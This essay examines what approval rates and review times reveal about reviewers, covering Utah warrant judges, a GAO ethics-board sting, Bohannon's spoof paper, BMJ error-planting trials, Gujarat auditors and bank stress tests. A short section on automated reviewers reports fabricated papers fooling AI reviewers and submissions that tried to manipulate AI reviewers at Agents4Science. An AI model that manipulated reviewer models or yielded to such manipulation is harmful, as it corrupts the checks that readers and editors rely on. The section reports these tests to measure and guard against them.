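*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) provides direct evidence of how judges spend their time on criminal searches. It covers nearly every electronic warrant application in Utah from March 2017 to January 2020. A police officer fills in an online form and an affidavit, a sworn statement of why the search is justified. The judge on call gets an alert, opens the document and makes a decision. Utah's system records the time of each step to the second, including when the judge first opens the file, and it may be the only US state system that does so.

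After dropping 17 reviews that had apparently lasted more than 60 hours, de Figueiredo and colleagues had 33,448 reviews by about 120 judges. Times are in minutes and seconds:

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,809 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,193 | 2:33 | 6:53 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,446 | 0:29 | 6:28 | 38:05 |
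| All | 33,448 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

As with the surveillance court, the approval rate depends on what is counted. Judges approved 89% of all the submissions that they or the officers dealt with. They approved 90% of warrants at the first attempt, or over 93% excluding withdrawn submissions. Officers can revise and resubmit, and one submitted the same warrant 17 times. Judges eventually approved 97% of warrants, or 98% excluding withdrawals.

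These judges do refuse some requests, and de Figueiredo and colleagues reject the idea that the process is a pure rubber stamp. They worry about how closely the judges examine the requests they approve.

### Why time is better evidence than the approval rate

A careful judge and a careless one might both approve 98% of applications, but they are much less likely to spend the same amount of time on them. The time spent limits how much attention a judge can have given an application, since nobody can properly read a thousand words of legal prose in twenty seconds. But a long time doesn't guarantee close attention, because a judge may open a file and then do something else, which is one reason to prefer the medians in the table to the means.

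A judge could plausibly read a typical affidavit in the typical review time of 2 minutes 50 seconds. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, so the judge would have to read about 345 words a minute. An average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute and would need just over four minutes, but judges are practised readers of legal documents. However, the judge also had to decide within that time whether the law allowed the search, and then issue the warrant.

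Judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits were of ordinary length, with a median of 1,008 words, and the median review took 43 seconds. A judge would have to read 1,400 words a minute to finish the median affidavit in that time. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

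De Figueiredo and colleagues also looked at whether longer affidavits took longer to approve, as they should if judges read them. The correlation between length and approval time was 0.069, so length accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in time.

That number is weak evidence because the data still included reviews of up to 43 hours, and a few warrants left open in a forgotten browser tab could hide a real relationship between review time and length. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the district, the time and the judge's background, every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute of review. People can scan a page for a particular word at roughly that speed, so this looks more like judges skimming the additional text than ignoring it.

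Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, which de Figueiredo and colleagues see as a sign that judges expect to approve. A refusal could be quicker, since one missing element is enough to reject an application, while an approval requires all of them. But the recorded time for a denial includes giving a reason, whereas the system fills in most of an approved warrant automatically, so some of the extra four minutes may be typing. Having to give a reason also makes refusing more work than approving, which may discourage tired judges from refusing late at night.

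### Innocent explanations

Judges and lawyers who saw early results suggested several reasons why a short review might be a good one. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested them by removing the warrants that each explanation covered:

| Approvals included | Median time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving cases, which are short and nearly identical | 3:11 |
| Without affidavits that closely match another one | 2:38 |
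| Without resubmissions, where a judge may need to check only one correction | 2:53 |

None of these affects the result much. Removing the near-duplicates even lowers the median, apparently because affidavits with a close match tended to be longer.

A more promising explanation is that judges skip the padding, such as standard wording and the account of the officer's career known as the "hero statement". The researchers used a language model to extract the facts of each case, which cut the median length to 465 words. The correlation between length and review time was still just 0.066. But an ordinary reader could read 465 words in under two minutes, so a judge who read only the facts would have had enough time in the median case. This partly defends the typical review, but does much less to defend the approvals that took under a minute, where the facts alone had a median length of 438 words.

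Judges may also stop reading once they have seen enough. The researchers can't rule this out. They note, though, that a fact near the end can undermine one near the beginning, and that a warrant may ask for six things when the evidence supports only the first.

The researchers read some of the approved warrants to see whether speed had led to mistakes. Most of the 231 they chose at random seemed justified, but several had very little support. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show. The researchers then read 40 of the approvals that had taken a minute or less. One officer had entered "a rose gold iPhone" in the box for the premises to be searched. The judge approved the application in 39 seconds, and the resulting warrant allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and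 a broken screen protector, without identifying its owner. This was probably harmless, because the officer knew which phone was meant, but it is hard to believe that anyone who had read the warrant would have signed it.

### The same pile, different judges

Nobody knows how many applications deserved approval, but comparing judges partly gets around this problem. Judges in a district take turns on call, so over time they should see a broadly similar mix of applications. Yet some approved nearly everything while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. In one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long over a typical approval as the fastest.

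If two judges receive equally good applications and one approves 99% while the other approves 79%, at least one of them is getting a lot of cases wrong. But we can't tell from the approval rates alone whether the lenient judge is approving bad applications, the strict one is refusing good ones, or both.

How quickly a judge approves warrants is a poor guide to how lenient the judge is. Judges who had been criminal defence lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster than others, after adjusting for other factors, perhaps because they had spent years looking for the flaws that get evidence thrown out. Former prosecutors were less likely to approve warrants, though the researchers had expected them to be sympathetic to the police. These are correlations among a small number of judges and may have other causes.

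The judges' cases were not perfectly comparable either. Several Utah officers said they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. Clarke's account leaves out this form of self-selection. An applicant who knows what reviewers want can drop a weak proposal, improve it or take it to someone less demanding. If weak applications tend to go to lenient judges, the gap in approval rates understates how differently the judges would treat the same application.

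### The judiciary's objections

In April 2026 the Utah judiciary disputed the study in a statement to a local station. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary had raised concerns about the methods and pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, but the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. In the judiciary's own data, the average review took about 12 minutes.

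The disagreement about review time is smaller than it looks. KSL NewsRadio reported the study's three-minute figure as an average, but it is a median. The study's mean was about nine minutes. A few very long reviews can raise a mean to nine or twelve minutes even when half of all reviews take three minutes or less. Unless the judiciary publishes a median, its figure doesn't contradict the study's main finding.

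The complaint about inaccurate data could be more serious, but KSL NewsRadio didn't report what the inaccuracies were. One possibility is that some recorded review times were too short. During the research, some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and the clock may have restarted when they logged back in. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they admit that a restarted clock would probably leave no trace in their version of the data.

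Short reviews predate this software. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, researchers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

### Telling self-selection from inattention

Clarke's explanation and the rubber-stamp charge come apart once there is something to look at besides final verdicts:

| Record | If applicants are selective and the reviewer is careful | If the reviewer is inattentive |
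|---|---|---|
| Final approval rate | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Changes to drafts | Common where drafts are weak, and they fix real faults | Rare or trivial |
| Withdrawals | Often follow a question or warning from the reviewer | Seldom do |
| Time spent | More for long or difficult applications | Little, whatever the application |
| Errors found later | Mostly ones the reviewer had no way of seeing | Many that were visible on the page |

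On this evidence, the surveillance court appears more attentive than one would guess from its approval rate. It changes or rejects many drafts, and judges would have needed access to the FBI's files to catch most of the errors that auditors found. Someone has to check the applicant's facts or argue the other side, because judges could not catch those errors by reading applications more carefully.

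In Utah the signs of inattention are stronger, at least for the quickest reviews. The iPhone warrant was wrong on its face. But judges turned down about 6% of first submissions and officers withdrew another 4%, so an officer with a hopeless application could not count on approval. Plausibly, the judges stop the obviously bad applications and miss many of the subtler faults, as de Figueiredo and colleagues also conclude.

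The two explanations can both be true. If judges stop reading affidavits, officers may keep writing careful ones for a while out of habit. Once officers notice, the affidavits can get worse without any change in the approval rate. Records of errors would reveal the decline, and the share of searches that find what the police were looking for might too. De Figueiredo and colleagues plan to study that share next.

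They also suggest that courts have a second judge re-examine a random selection of decisions. Utah's court system currently keeps the applications that judges approve, but state agencies delete the refused and withdrawn ones within weeks or months, so anyone checking past decisions can look for false approvals but has almost no way of finding false refusals.

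## Experiments with planted proposals and randomised reviewers

Approval records seldom show how many unsound proposals came in, so they usually can't be used to estimate *q*, the chance that a reviewer approves an unsound proposal. An experimenter can estimate *q* directly by writing many proposals with serious faults, submitting them as if they were real, and calculating the share of these planted proposals that reviewers approve.

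The estimate also limits how informative an approval can be. An approval's likelihood ratio, *p*/*q*, can't exceed 1/*q*. If a reviewer passes half of the planted proposals, their approval can at most double the odds that a proposal is sound, and only if they never refuse a sound one.

Measuring *p* requires a second set of planted proposals that have no flaws. Experimenters often leave this set out, and without it, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

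### A surgical gel and three ethics boards

In 2008, GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for women recovering from surgery. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how they sent the study protocol to three independent institutional review boards, which are private and charge to review other organisations' research. The investigators chose these three because the boards seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. The gel matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in the FDA's own guidance, and the protocol was vague about parts of the study.

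Two boards rejected the first version and asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram on which the researcher would mark incisions. GAO withdrew the protocol before either board reviewed it again. A member of one board later called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

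The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for a consent form that a fifth-grade reader could understand. After receiving one, the board approved the study by seven votes to none.

The record of a March 2009 hearing on the test, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), gives some idea of how this happened. The protocol called for pouring a litre of the gel into a patient's abdomen and identified only 2.5% of the gel's contents. Coast's chair told the committee she had voted yes without reading the whole protocol, relying on a doctor who had told the board the gel was probably very safe.

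The three boards received slightly different cases. GAO told Coast, and apparently only Coast, that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. This claim made the study easier to approve, though a quick search of the FDA's database would have found no such clearance. The claim may not have mattered much, because the doctor had written to his colleagues that a lack of FDA approval wouldn't change his recommendation.

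None of the boards questioned the researcher's licence, which was dated 1990 and came from a state where doctors must renew every two years. The two boards that refused saw that the study was dangerous but missed the fraud. All three might have approved a less alarming product from a better-informed fraudster.

### What one approval adds to 356

The committee also had Coast's voting record. Representative Edward Markey said at the hearing that the board had reviewed 356 proposals in five years and approved every one, with a single dissent among 2,492 individual votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count, saying that the company had approved more studies and that later audits had overturned some of its approvals.

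How damning the record is depends on how many of the companies' proposals were sound. Suppose a careful board approves every sound proposal and 5% of unsound ones. It would approve 356 in a row about 70% of the time if 99.9% of proposals were sound, but only about 3% of the time if 99% were. Nobody outside the board could tell which share of sound proposals was closer to the truth.

The gel proposal didn't have this problem, because GAO knew it was unsound. A board that approves everything was certain to pass it, while the careful board had a 5% chance of doing so. One approval therefore raises the odds that Coast approved everything by a factor of 20, whatever its usual applicants were like.

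One test reveals much less about ethics boards in general. With one approval in three, the 95% confidence interval for the false-approval rate runs from about 1% to 91%, and GAO had sought out boards with light paperwork. Dueber complained that GAO should have tested 40 or 50 boards. A larger sample would have given a better picture of the industry, but it wouldn't have changed what his own board did.

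For patients, the most lenient board may matter more than the average one. A company can apply to several, and GAO's first emails told the boards that it was shopping around. If every board independently had a 10% chance of approving a bad study, a company that applied to ten would have a 65% chance of at least one approval. In 2002, federal officials considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals, but they dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping was not a serious problem. An FDA official told the hearing that a real company would also have needed the FDA's permission to test this gel, but it would have been up to the company to ask.

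Coast had a commercial reason to please applicants, like a certifier that sells to the people it examines. It had sent GAO a coupon that offered a free review worth $1,300 and invited researchers to "coast through your next study". Dueber replied that the board members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. Coast announced in April that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

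GAO planted two other applications. It registered a fake ethics board with HHS. The board's office was a mailbox, and its president, according to the committee's chairman, was a three-legged dog. A real company sent this board a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery. GAO then named the board in an application for an *assurance*, which an organisation needs before it can receive HHS money for research on people, and HHS approved the application. Officials told GAO that they check whether such applications are complete, not whether they are true, so the process is very close to one that rejects only blank forms.

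HHS argued that anyone who lied on the form would probably be caught when they applied for federal money, and GAO never tested that stage. But the approval, though it conveyed almost no information, misled people whose job was to be suspicious. One of the two boards that refused the gel told GAO that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

Nobody seems to have followed this up with a test large enough to estimate a rate. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) still called for better federal oversight of the boards and for work on how effective they are.

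### A flawed paper sent to 304 publishers

Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, ran a much larger test in 2013, which he described in the journal's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* He wrote a program that generated hundreds of versions of one paper, each claiming that a molecule from some lichen slows the growth of some cancer cell. Every version had the same flaws. The text claimed that a higher dose had a larger effect, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells also received alcohol, which is toxic to cells, but the comparison cells didn't. Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard helped him make the mistakes obvious and dull.

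He sent one version to each of 304 open-access publishers, which charge authors a fee when they publish a paper. By the time the article went to press, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. The other 49 had abandoned their websites or not yet decided.

Bohannon took his publishers from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which tries to list credible journals, and from a list that the librarian Jeffrey Beall kept of publishers he considered predatory. The last column below is 1/*q*, the highest possible likelihood ratio of an acceptance when the alternative is a paper as bad as the one he submitted.

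| Publishers that reached a decision | Accepted the paper | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 1.6 |
| In the Directory | 45% | 2.2 |
| On Beall's list | 82% | 1.2 |

The overall figure depends on which publishers Bohannon sampled, and he deliberately included 137 from Beall's list. The figure for the Directory is more worrying, because a librarian might reasonably have used the Directory to decide which journals to trust.

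Peer review did surprisingly little to stop the paper. Of the 106 journals that showed any sign of reviewing it, 70% accepted it, while the published figures imply an acceptance rate of only about 56% among journals with no visible review. Review probably didn't raise the acceptance rate. Many good editors rejected the paper on sight, which lowered the rate among journals with no visible review.

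Only 36 submissions drew reviewer comments that recognised any of the scientific problems. The editors, who made the final decision, accepted 16 of those anyway, and most of these publishers earned a fee when they accepted a paper.

The experiment had no control group of subscription journals, so it can't show that open-access journals are worse. In Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), Bohannon agreed that this was a limitation. His invented authors worked at African institutes that didn't exist, and some editors may have rejected the paper because they had never heard of the institute. He didn't also submit a sound paper from the same invented authors. Doing so would have shown how many of the 98 rejections were based on the science.

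Some editors objected that journals have to trust their authors. That is a reasonable defence for missing forged data, and Coast could say something similar about the forged licence. It is weak here because the graph contradicted the text, which a reviewer could see without suspecting anybody of lying.

### Nine errors in a medical paper

The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) tested how many errors its reviewers notice. It took reports of three published clinical trials, removed the authors' names, and inserted nine major errors into each. It invited 607 reviewers to take part, and according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* they found an average of 2.6 of the nine. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and that the average ranged from 2.58 to about 3 across papers.

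A reviewer who finds 2.6 out of nine errors on average has about a 29% chance of noticing any one of them. If the chances were independent, only about one reviewer in 20 would miss all nine. But a real paper may have just one fatal error, which one reviewer would miss 71% of the time and three independent reviewers would all miss 36% of the time. Three reviewers would probably do worse in practice, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

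The reviewers also differed a lot from one another. For the paper with the lowest average number of errors caught, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, compared with about 1.4 expected if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error. An author's chances therefore depend partly on who reviews the paper, just as an applicant's depend partly on which Utah judge they get.

Lack of time is probably not the main explanation. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the BMJ's trial of reviewer training spent an average of nearly two hours on each manuscript, far longer than three minutes.

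Training reviewers helped a little at best. In the BMJ's trial, reviewers who worked through a self-taught package found more errors and rejected more papers, but *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* notes that the improvement didn't seem to last. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied between trials and the estimate was imprecise.

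More rejections are a good sign when every paper in the test is bad. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reviewing, because training may simply have made reviewers more inclined to reject. Sending the unaltered versions to another group of reviewers would test this. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, and a mixture of altered and unaltered manuscripts would give estimates of both *p* and *q*.

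### Automated reviewers

Language models now write many reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a Pangram Labs analysis that flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

*BadScientist* (2025) ran a version of Bohannon's test on AI reviewers, using fabricated papers written to look convincing. The reviewers accepted them at high rates. Like the 16 journals in Bohannon's test, they often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then recommended acceptance anyway. Adding explicit integrity checks sometimes raised the acceptance rate.

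The models were barely better than chance at identifying the fabricated papers, and a method that caught more of them also raised more false alarms about genuine papers. At that level of accuracy, a stricter threshold mostly refuses more papers of both kinds, which doesn't make an acceptance more informative. The detectors ran on OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all from early 2025, so newer models may well do better.

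*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference that used three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, as its first reviewers. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went on to human experts. A separate check caught two papers that tried to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. Without planted papers, they couldn't know how many other attempts had got through.

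The organisers had tuned their reviewers' instructions until the scores tracked human scores on past ICLR papers. This is a sensible way to make reviewers agree with people, but a poor way to make them find errors if people miss most of the errors in a paper. The three models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, which could mean that they gave high scores to the same good papers or to the same bad ones.

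*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* offers a possible reason why AI reviewers are lenient. More than 85% of published results are positive, so a model trained on the literature learns from few examples of failed research. The paper proposes showing models structured records of failures, but nobody has yet tested whether this works.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A reviewer may see a fault and still not report it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the terms on which auditors worked and so showed what would lead them to report the faults they saw, which can't be learned from planted proposals alone.

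Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in air and water, and report to the state regulator. A reading under the legal limit is in effect an approval, while one over it can lead to a fine, or to the regulator closing the plant or cutting off its electricity.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average plant that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. There were safeguards on paper, including a rule that an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' certificates. The regulator still thought the reports were unreliable and gave them only a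 cursory look.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
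| Checks on readings | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the repeat checks |

The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

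### What the auditors reported

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Suspiciously many reported readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower readings. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The 29% isn't *q*, because it is a share of all audits and includes those of clean plants. If half of the true readings were over the limit, auditors under the old rules were passing 58% of the bad ones, and a pass could have had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.7. With 6% false reports and the same half over the limit, *q* would be 12% and the ceiling would be 8.3. (The half is invented for the example, but any plausible share gives a large improvement.)

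Some of the reports counted as false may have been accurate on the day of the audit, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly for the visit. The repeat checks came unannounced, typically about ten days later. Such preparation can't easily explain the improvement, because plants under the new rules had at least as much reason to clean up for a visit. The selection of plants under the old rules for repeat checks is a weaker point in the design. The researchers chose them partly to cover auditors who worked in both groups, so the 29% may not be typical of all plants.

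That choice did let the researchers compare each auditor with itself, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year. The results held in this comparison, with the same firms reporting more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. They could have reported a failure under the old rules too, but those rules made doing so bad for business.

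The experiment introduced all the parts of the new system together, so it can't show which of them produced the results or whether any would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would leave a plant free to bribe its auditor, and repeat checks alone would leave auditors competing for a reputation as lenient. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. The extra money is unlikely to explain the results by itself, because it averaged 21,000 rupees per audit, while doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees in costs. Some non-experimental evidence also suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reporting in the second year.

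The repeat checks served the same purpose as planted proposals. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which an employer changes something at random to see whether a monitor reports it. The Gujarat experiment didn't need planted pollution, because there was already enough real pollution and engineers could measure it. Reviewers of research proposals or warrant applications seldom have such an easy way to find out the truth afterwards.

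### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average emissions at plants under the new rules had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. The audits were over by then, so the plants were not just reducing emissions temporarily for an auditor's visit.

Dirty plants also don't appear to have dropped out of the system. Around 30% of plants failed to submit an audit each year, for reasons ranging from closure to refusal, but the share was similar in the two groups.

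The self-selection models predict that a credible threat of refusal will improve what applicants submit. These plants couldn't choose whether to be subject to the audit rules, so the improvement came from cleaner production. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. Duflo and colleagues think this is because Gujarat's regulator, despite its low opinion of audits, frequently punishes plants when it has evidence of a violation, and saves its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. A plant only slightly over the limit therefore risked less from an honest audit.

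## Bank stress tests and what markets learned from a pass

Nobody can measure a bank's soundness as directly as the engineers in Gujarat measured smoke. But investors price the shares of large banks every trading day, so if they learn something new from a supervisor's verdict, prices should move when it comes out.

A *bank stress test* estimates what a bad recession would do to a bank. Supervisors write a scenario, such as two years of falling output and house prices, and estimate the bank's losses and the income it would still earn. They subtract the net loss from the bank's *capital*, the shareholders' money and retained profits that absorb losses before depositors and lenders lose anything, and divide what is left by the bank's assets, weighted for risk. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $16 billion of capital, a ratio of 8%. A net loss of $10 billion would leave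 $6 billion of capital, or 3%. If the pass mark is 4%, or $8 billion, the bank has a *capital gap* of $2 billion.

An *event study* measures how much news an announcement contained. Researchers estimate how a share usually moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the share's actual movement around the announcement. The remainder is the *abnormal return*. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and it gains 10% on a day when the market gains 5%, its abnormal return is 4%.

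### Ten banks short out of nineteen

In early 2009 many investors couldn't tell which American banks were solvent. Federal supervisors tested the 19 largest, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets, and published the results that May. According to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the Federal Reserve's report on the test, banks in the test's scenario lost 9.1% of their loans over two years, a higher rate than US commercial banks had suffered in any two years since 1920.

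Ten of the 19 banks fell short. Their capital shortfalls at the end of 2008 totaled $185 billion, but the Federal Reserve counted asset sales, share conversions and earnings since then, which reduced the total to $74.6 billion. Citigroup's shortfall shrank from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion.

Supervisors normally keep bank examinations secret. This time they published each bank's estimated losses in eight categories, the income it could use to absorb them, and its capital shortfall. A bank with a shortfall had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out, and it could apply to the Treasury for capital. By November the ten banks with shortfalls had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). The Treasury's money also helped commit supervisors to reporting bad results, because they had less reason to avoid a bad result if it wouldn't bring the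 bank down.

### Europe's two tests

| | US, 2009 | EU, 2010 | EU, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks below the pass mark | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 capital and 4% common equity | 6% Tier 1 capital | 5% core Tier 1 capital |
| Published for each bank | Losses by category, income, capital gap | Capital ratios, holdings of EU government debt | About 3,400 data points |
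| Help for banks that fell short | US Treasury | National governments | Left to national authorities |

The European figures come from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) and its successor, the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011).

Much of the difference between ten failures and seven comes from the definition of capital. Tier 1 capital includes some preferred shares as well as common equity. The ten American banks that fell short had too little common equity, but on the final figures only two of them, GMAC and Regions, needed any new Tier 1 capital. If the Americans had used Europe's 2010 pass mark with their own scenario, they would have reported two failures instead of ten.

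Europe's scenario was also mild. In the 2010 test, supervisors assumed that the euro area's economy would shrink by 0.2% in the first year and 0.6% in the second, although the EU's economy had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. They also assumed that government debt would lose some of its market value but that no government would default.

The 2011 test used a stricter definition of capital, and banks knew about it in advance. The European Banking Authority counted capital that they raised by the end of April, and it noticed a cluster of board meetings in the last few days before the deadline. Banks raised about €50 billion in four months. Without that money, 20 banks would have failed instead of eight, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. The prospect of failing therefore did far more than the failures themselves, as in the models where applicants respond to a threat of refusal. (A ninety-first bank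 took the test, but the Authority published no result for it, so even the eight may be an undercount.)

### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

Allied Irish Banks narrowly passed the European stress test in July 2010, as Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* reported. That November, Ireland had to ask the EU and the International Monetary Fund for a loan, largely because of what its banks were costing the state.

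The 2011 results indicate how weak the Irish banks had been. Without the capital raised that year, the three in the test would have finished the scenario with a combined capital ratio of −0.1%, meaning that losses would have used up all their capital. With the new capital, their ratio was 9.8%, and all three passed.

Dexia and the other Belgian bank in the 2011 test both finished above 10%, twice the pass mark. Less than three months later, the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue Dexia and break it up.

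A defender of the tests could say that neither case proves a mistake. A pass means only that a bank would have enough capital in one scenario. Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow, a risk the 2010 test did not directly examine. In its 2011 report the European Banking Authority warned that a worsening government debt crisis could cut off banks' funding, and that getting every bank over 5% was "necessary but not sufficient".

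That defence is fair to the people who did the calculations, but it is not much help to someone who lent to Dexia because it had passed. A lender wants to know whether the bank will repay, including in a year when governments are in trouble. A reviewer can apply its own standard accurately and still approve many proposals that are unsound by the standard its audience cares about.

### How much should a verdict move a price?

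Suppose the 100 proposals judged by Reviewer B are banks, and each share is worth $100 if the bank is sound and nothing if it isn't. Before the verdict, each share trades at $80. A pass from B should raise the price to $88.40, a gain of 10.5%, and a failure should lower it to $28.60, a loss of 64%. A pass from Reviewer A, who approves everything, should leave it at $80.

Averaged over all 100 banks, the gains and losses from B's verdicts cancel out, as conservation of expected evidence requires, but the average *size* of the move is 18%. So a researcher who averages the returns of all the tested banks could find no effect even if the test was informative. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner raise this objection to the standard event study, which can't distinguish small abnormal returns from large ones in opposite directions. Their own analysis accounts for this problem, and they find that the Federal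 Reserve's tests produce information about both the tested banks and the industry as a whole.

Event studies can also miss information, because a verdict that investors have already worked out won't move prices but might still inform a depositor who doesn't follow bank shares. Prices also respond to a verdict's consequences, as well as to what investors learn from it. For example, a failure that forces a bank to sell new shares cheaply can hurt existing shareholders even if investors learn nothing about the bank's loans.

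### What American investors already knew

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied the 18 tested banks with traded shares. They estimated each share's usual behaviour from pre-crisis data for the year before July 2007, then measured abnormal returns over three trading days around each of four events. Half the banks turned out to have capital gaps.

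| Event in 2009 | Banks later found to have a gap | Banks later found to have enough capital |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Clarification of how supervisors would use it, February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Publication of the method, April | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Publication of the results, May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

These are simple averages. Weighting the banks by size reduces the two large gains to 16.8% and 10.1% and reverses the sign of several smaller figures, so only the large gains should count for much.

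The biggest market movement came more than two months before any results. During those three days in February, the Treasury explained the terms on which it would supply capital, and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that "the outcome of the stress test is not going to be fail or pass". He also said he saw no reason to nationalise banks when it wasn't necessary. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default fell by 0.29 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other banks'. The Treasury's terms mattered mainly to shareholders, so Peristiani and colleagues infer that at least part of the relief was about nationalisation, a possible consequence of a bad result.

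The February gains went almost entirely to banks that later turned out to have gaps. Investors must therefore have had a good idea of which banks were weak, and Peristiani and colleagues conclude that the division into two groups was not news to investors in May. That may be slightly too strong, because the group averages would also differ if investors had classified most of the banks correctly and been wrong about a few.

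Shares in the weaker banks rose when supervisors published the banks' capital gaps, probably because analysts had expected a total of $100 billion to $200 billion and the figure was only about $75 billion. To test this, Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's February price jump as a stand-in for the gap investors had expected, reasoning that the clarification was good news only for banks that investors thought would fall short.

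Among banks with the same February jump, a gap larger by 1% of assets went with a May return about 6 to 11 percentage points lower, depending on which other variables the calculation included. (The published table omits the gap's unit, but its averages fit only if the unit is a tenth of a percent of assets.) When the calculation left out the February jump, neither the size of the gap nor the label had a detectable effect.

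After controlling for the size of the gap, whether a bank had a gap at all made no statistically significant difference to its return. But with only 18 banks, the result is very imprecise. Having no gap was estimated to add 10 percentage points to a bank's return, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to about +27 points. The evidence that markets learned something from the size of the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learned nothing from whether a bank had one.

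Using the calm year before July 2007 as the baseline is also a problem, because a bank's shares react much more strongly to good or bad news about the economy when the bank is close to insolvency. Some of the "abnormal" gains in 2009 may therefore have been ordinary market movements in shares that had become more volatile.

### Labels and details

Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, did an event study of Europe's 2011 test, which released about 3,400 data points for each of the 90 banks. They found that investors treated the results as relevant and had not been able to anticipate them. On this evidence, the test gave the market useful information, even though many people remember it for passing Dexia.

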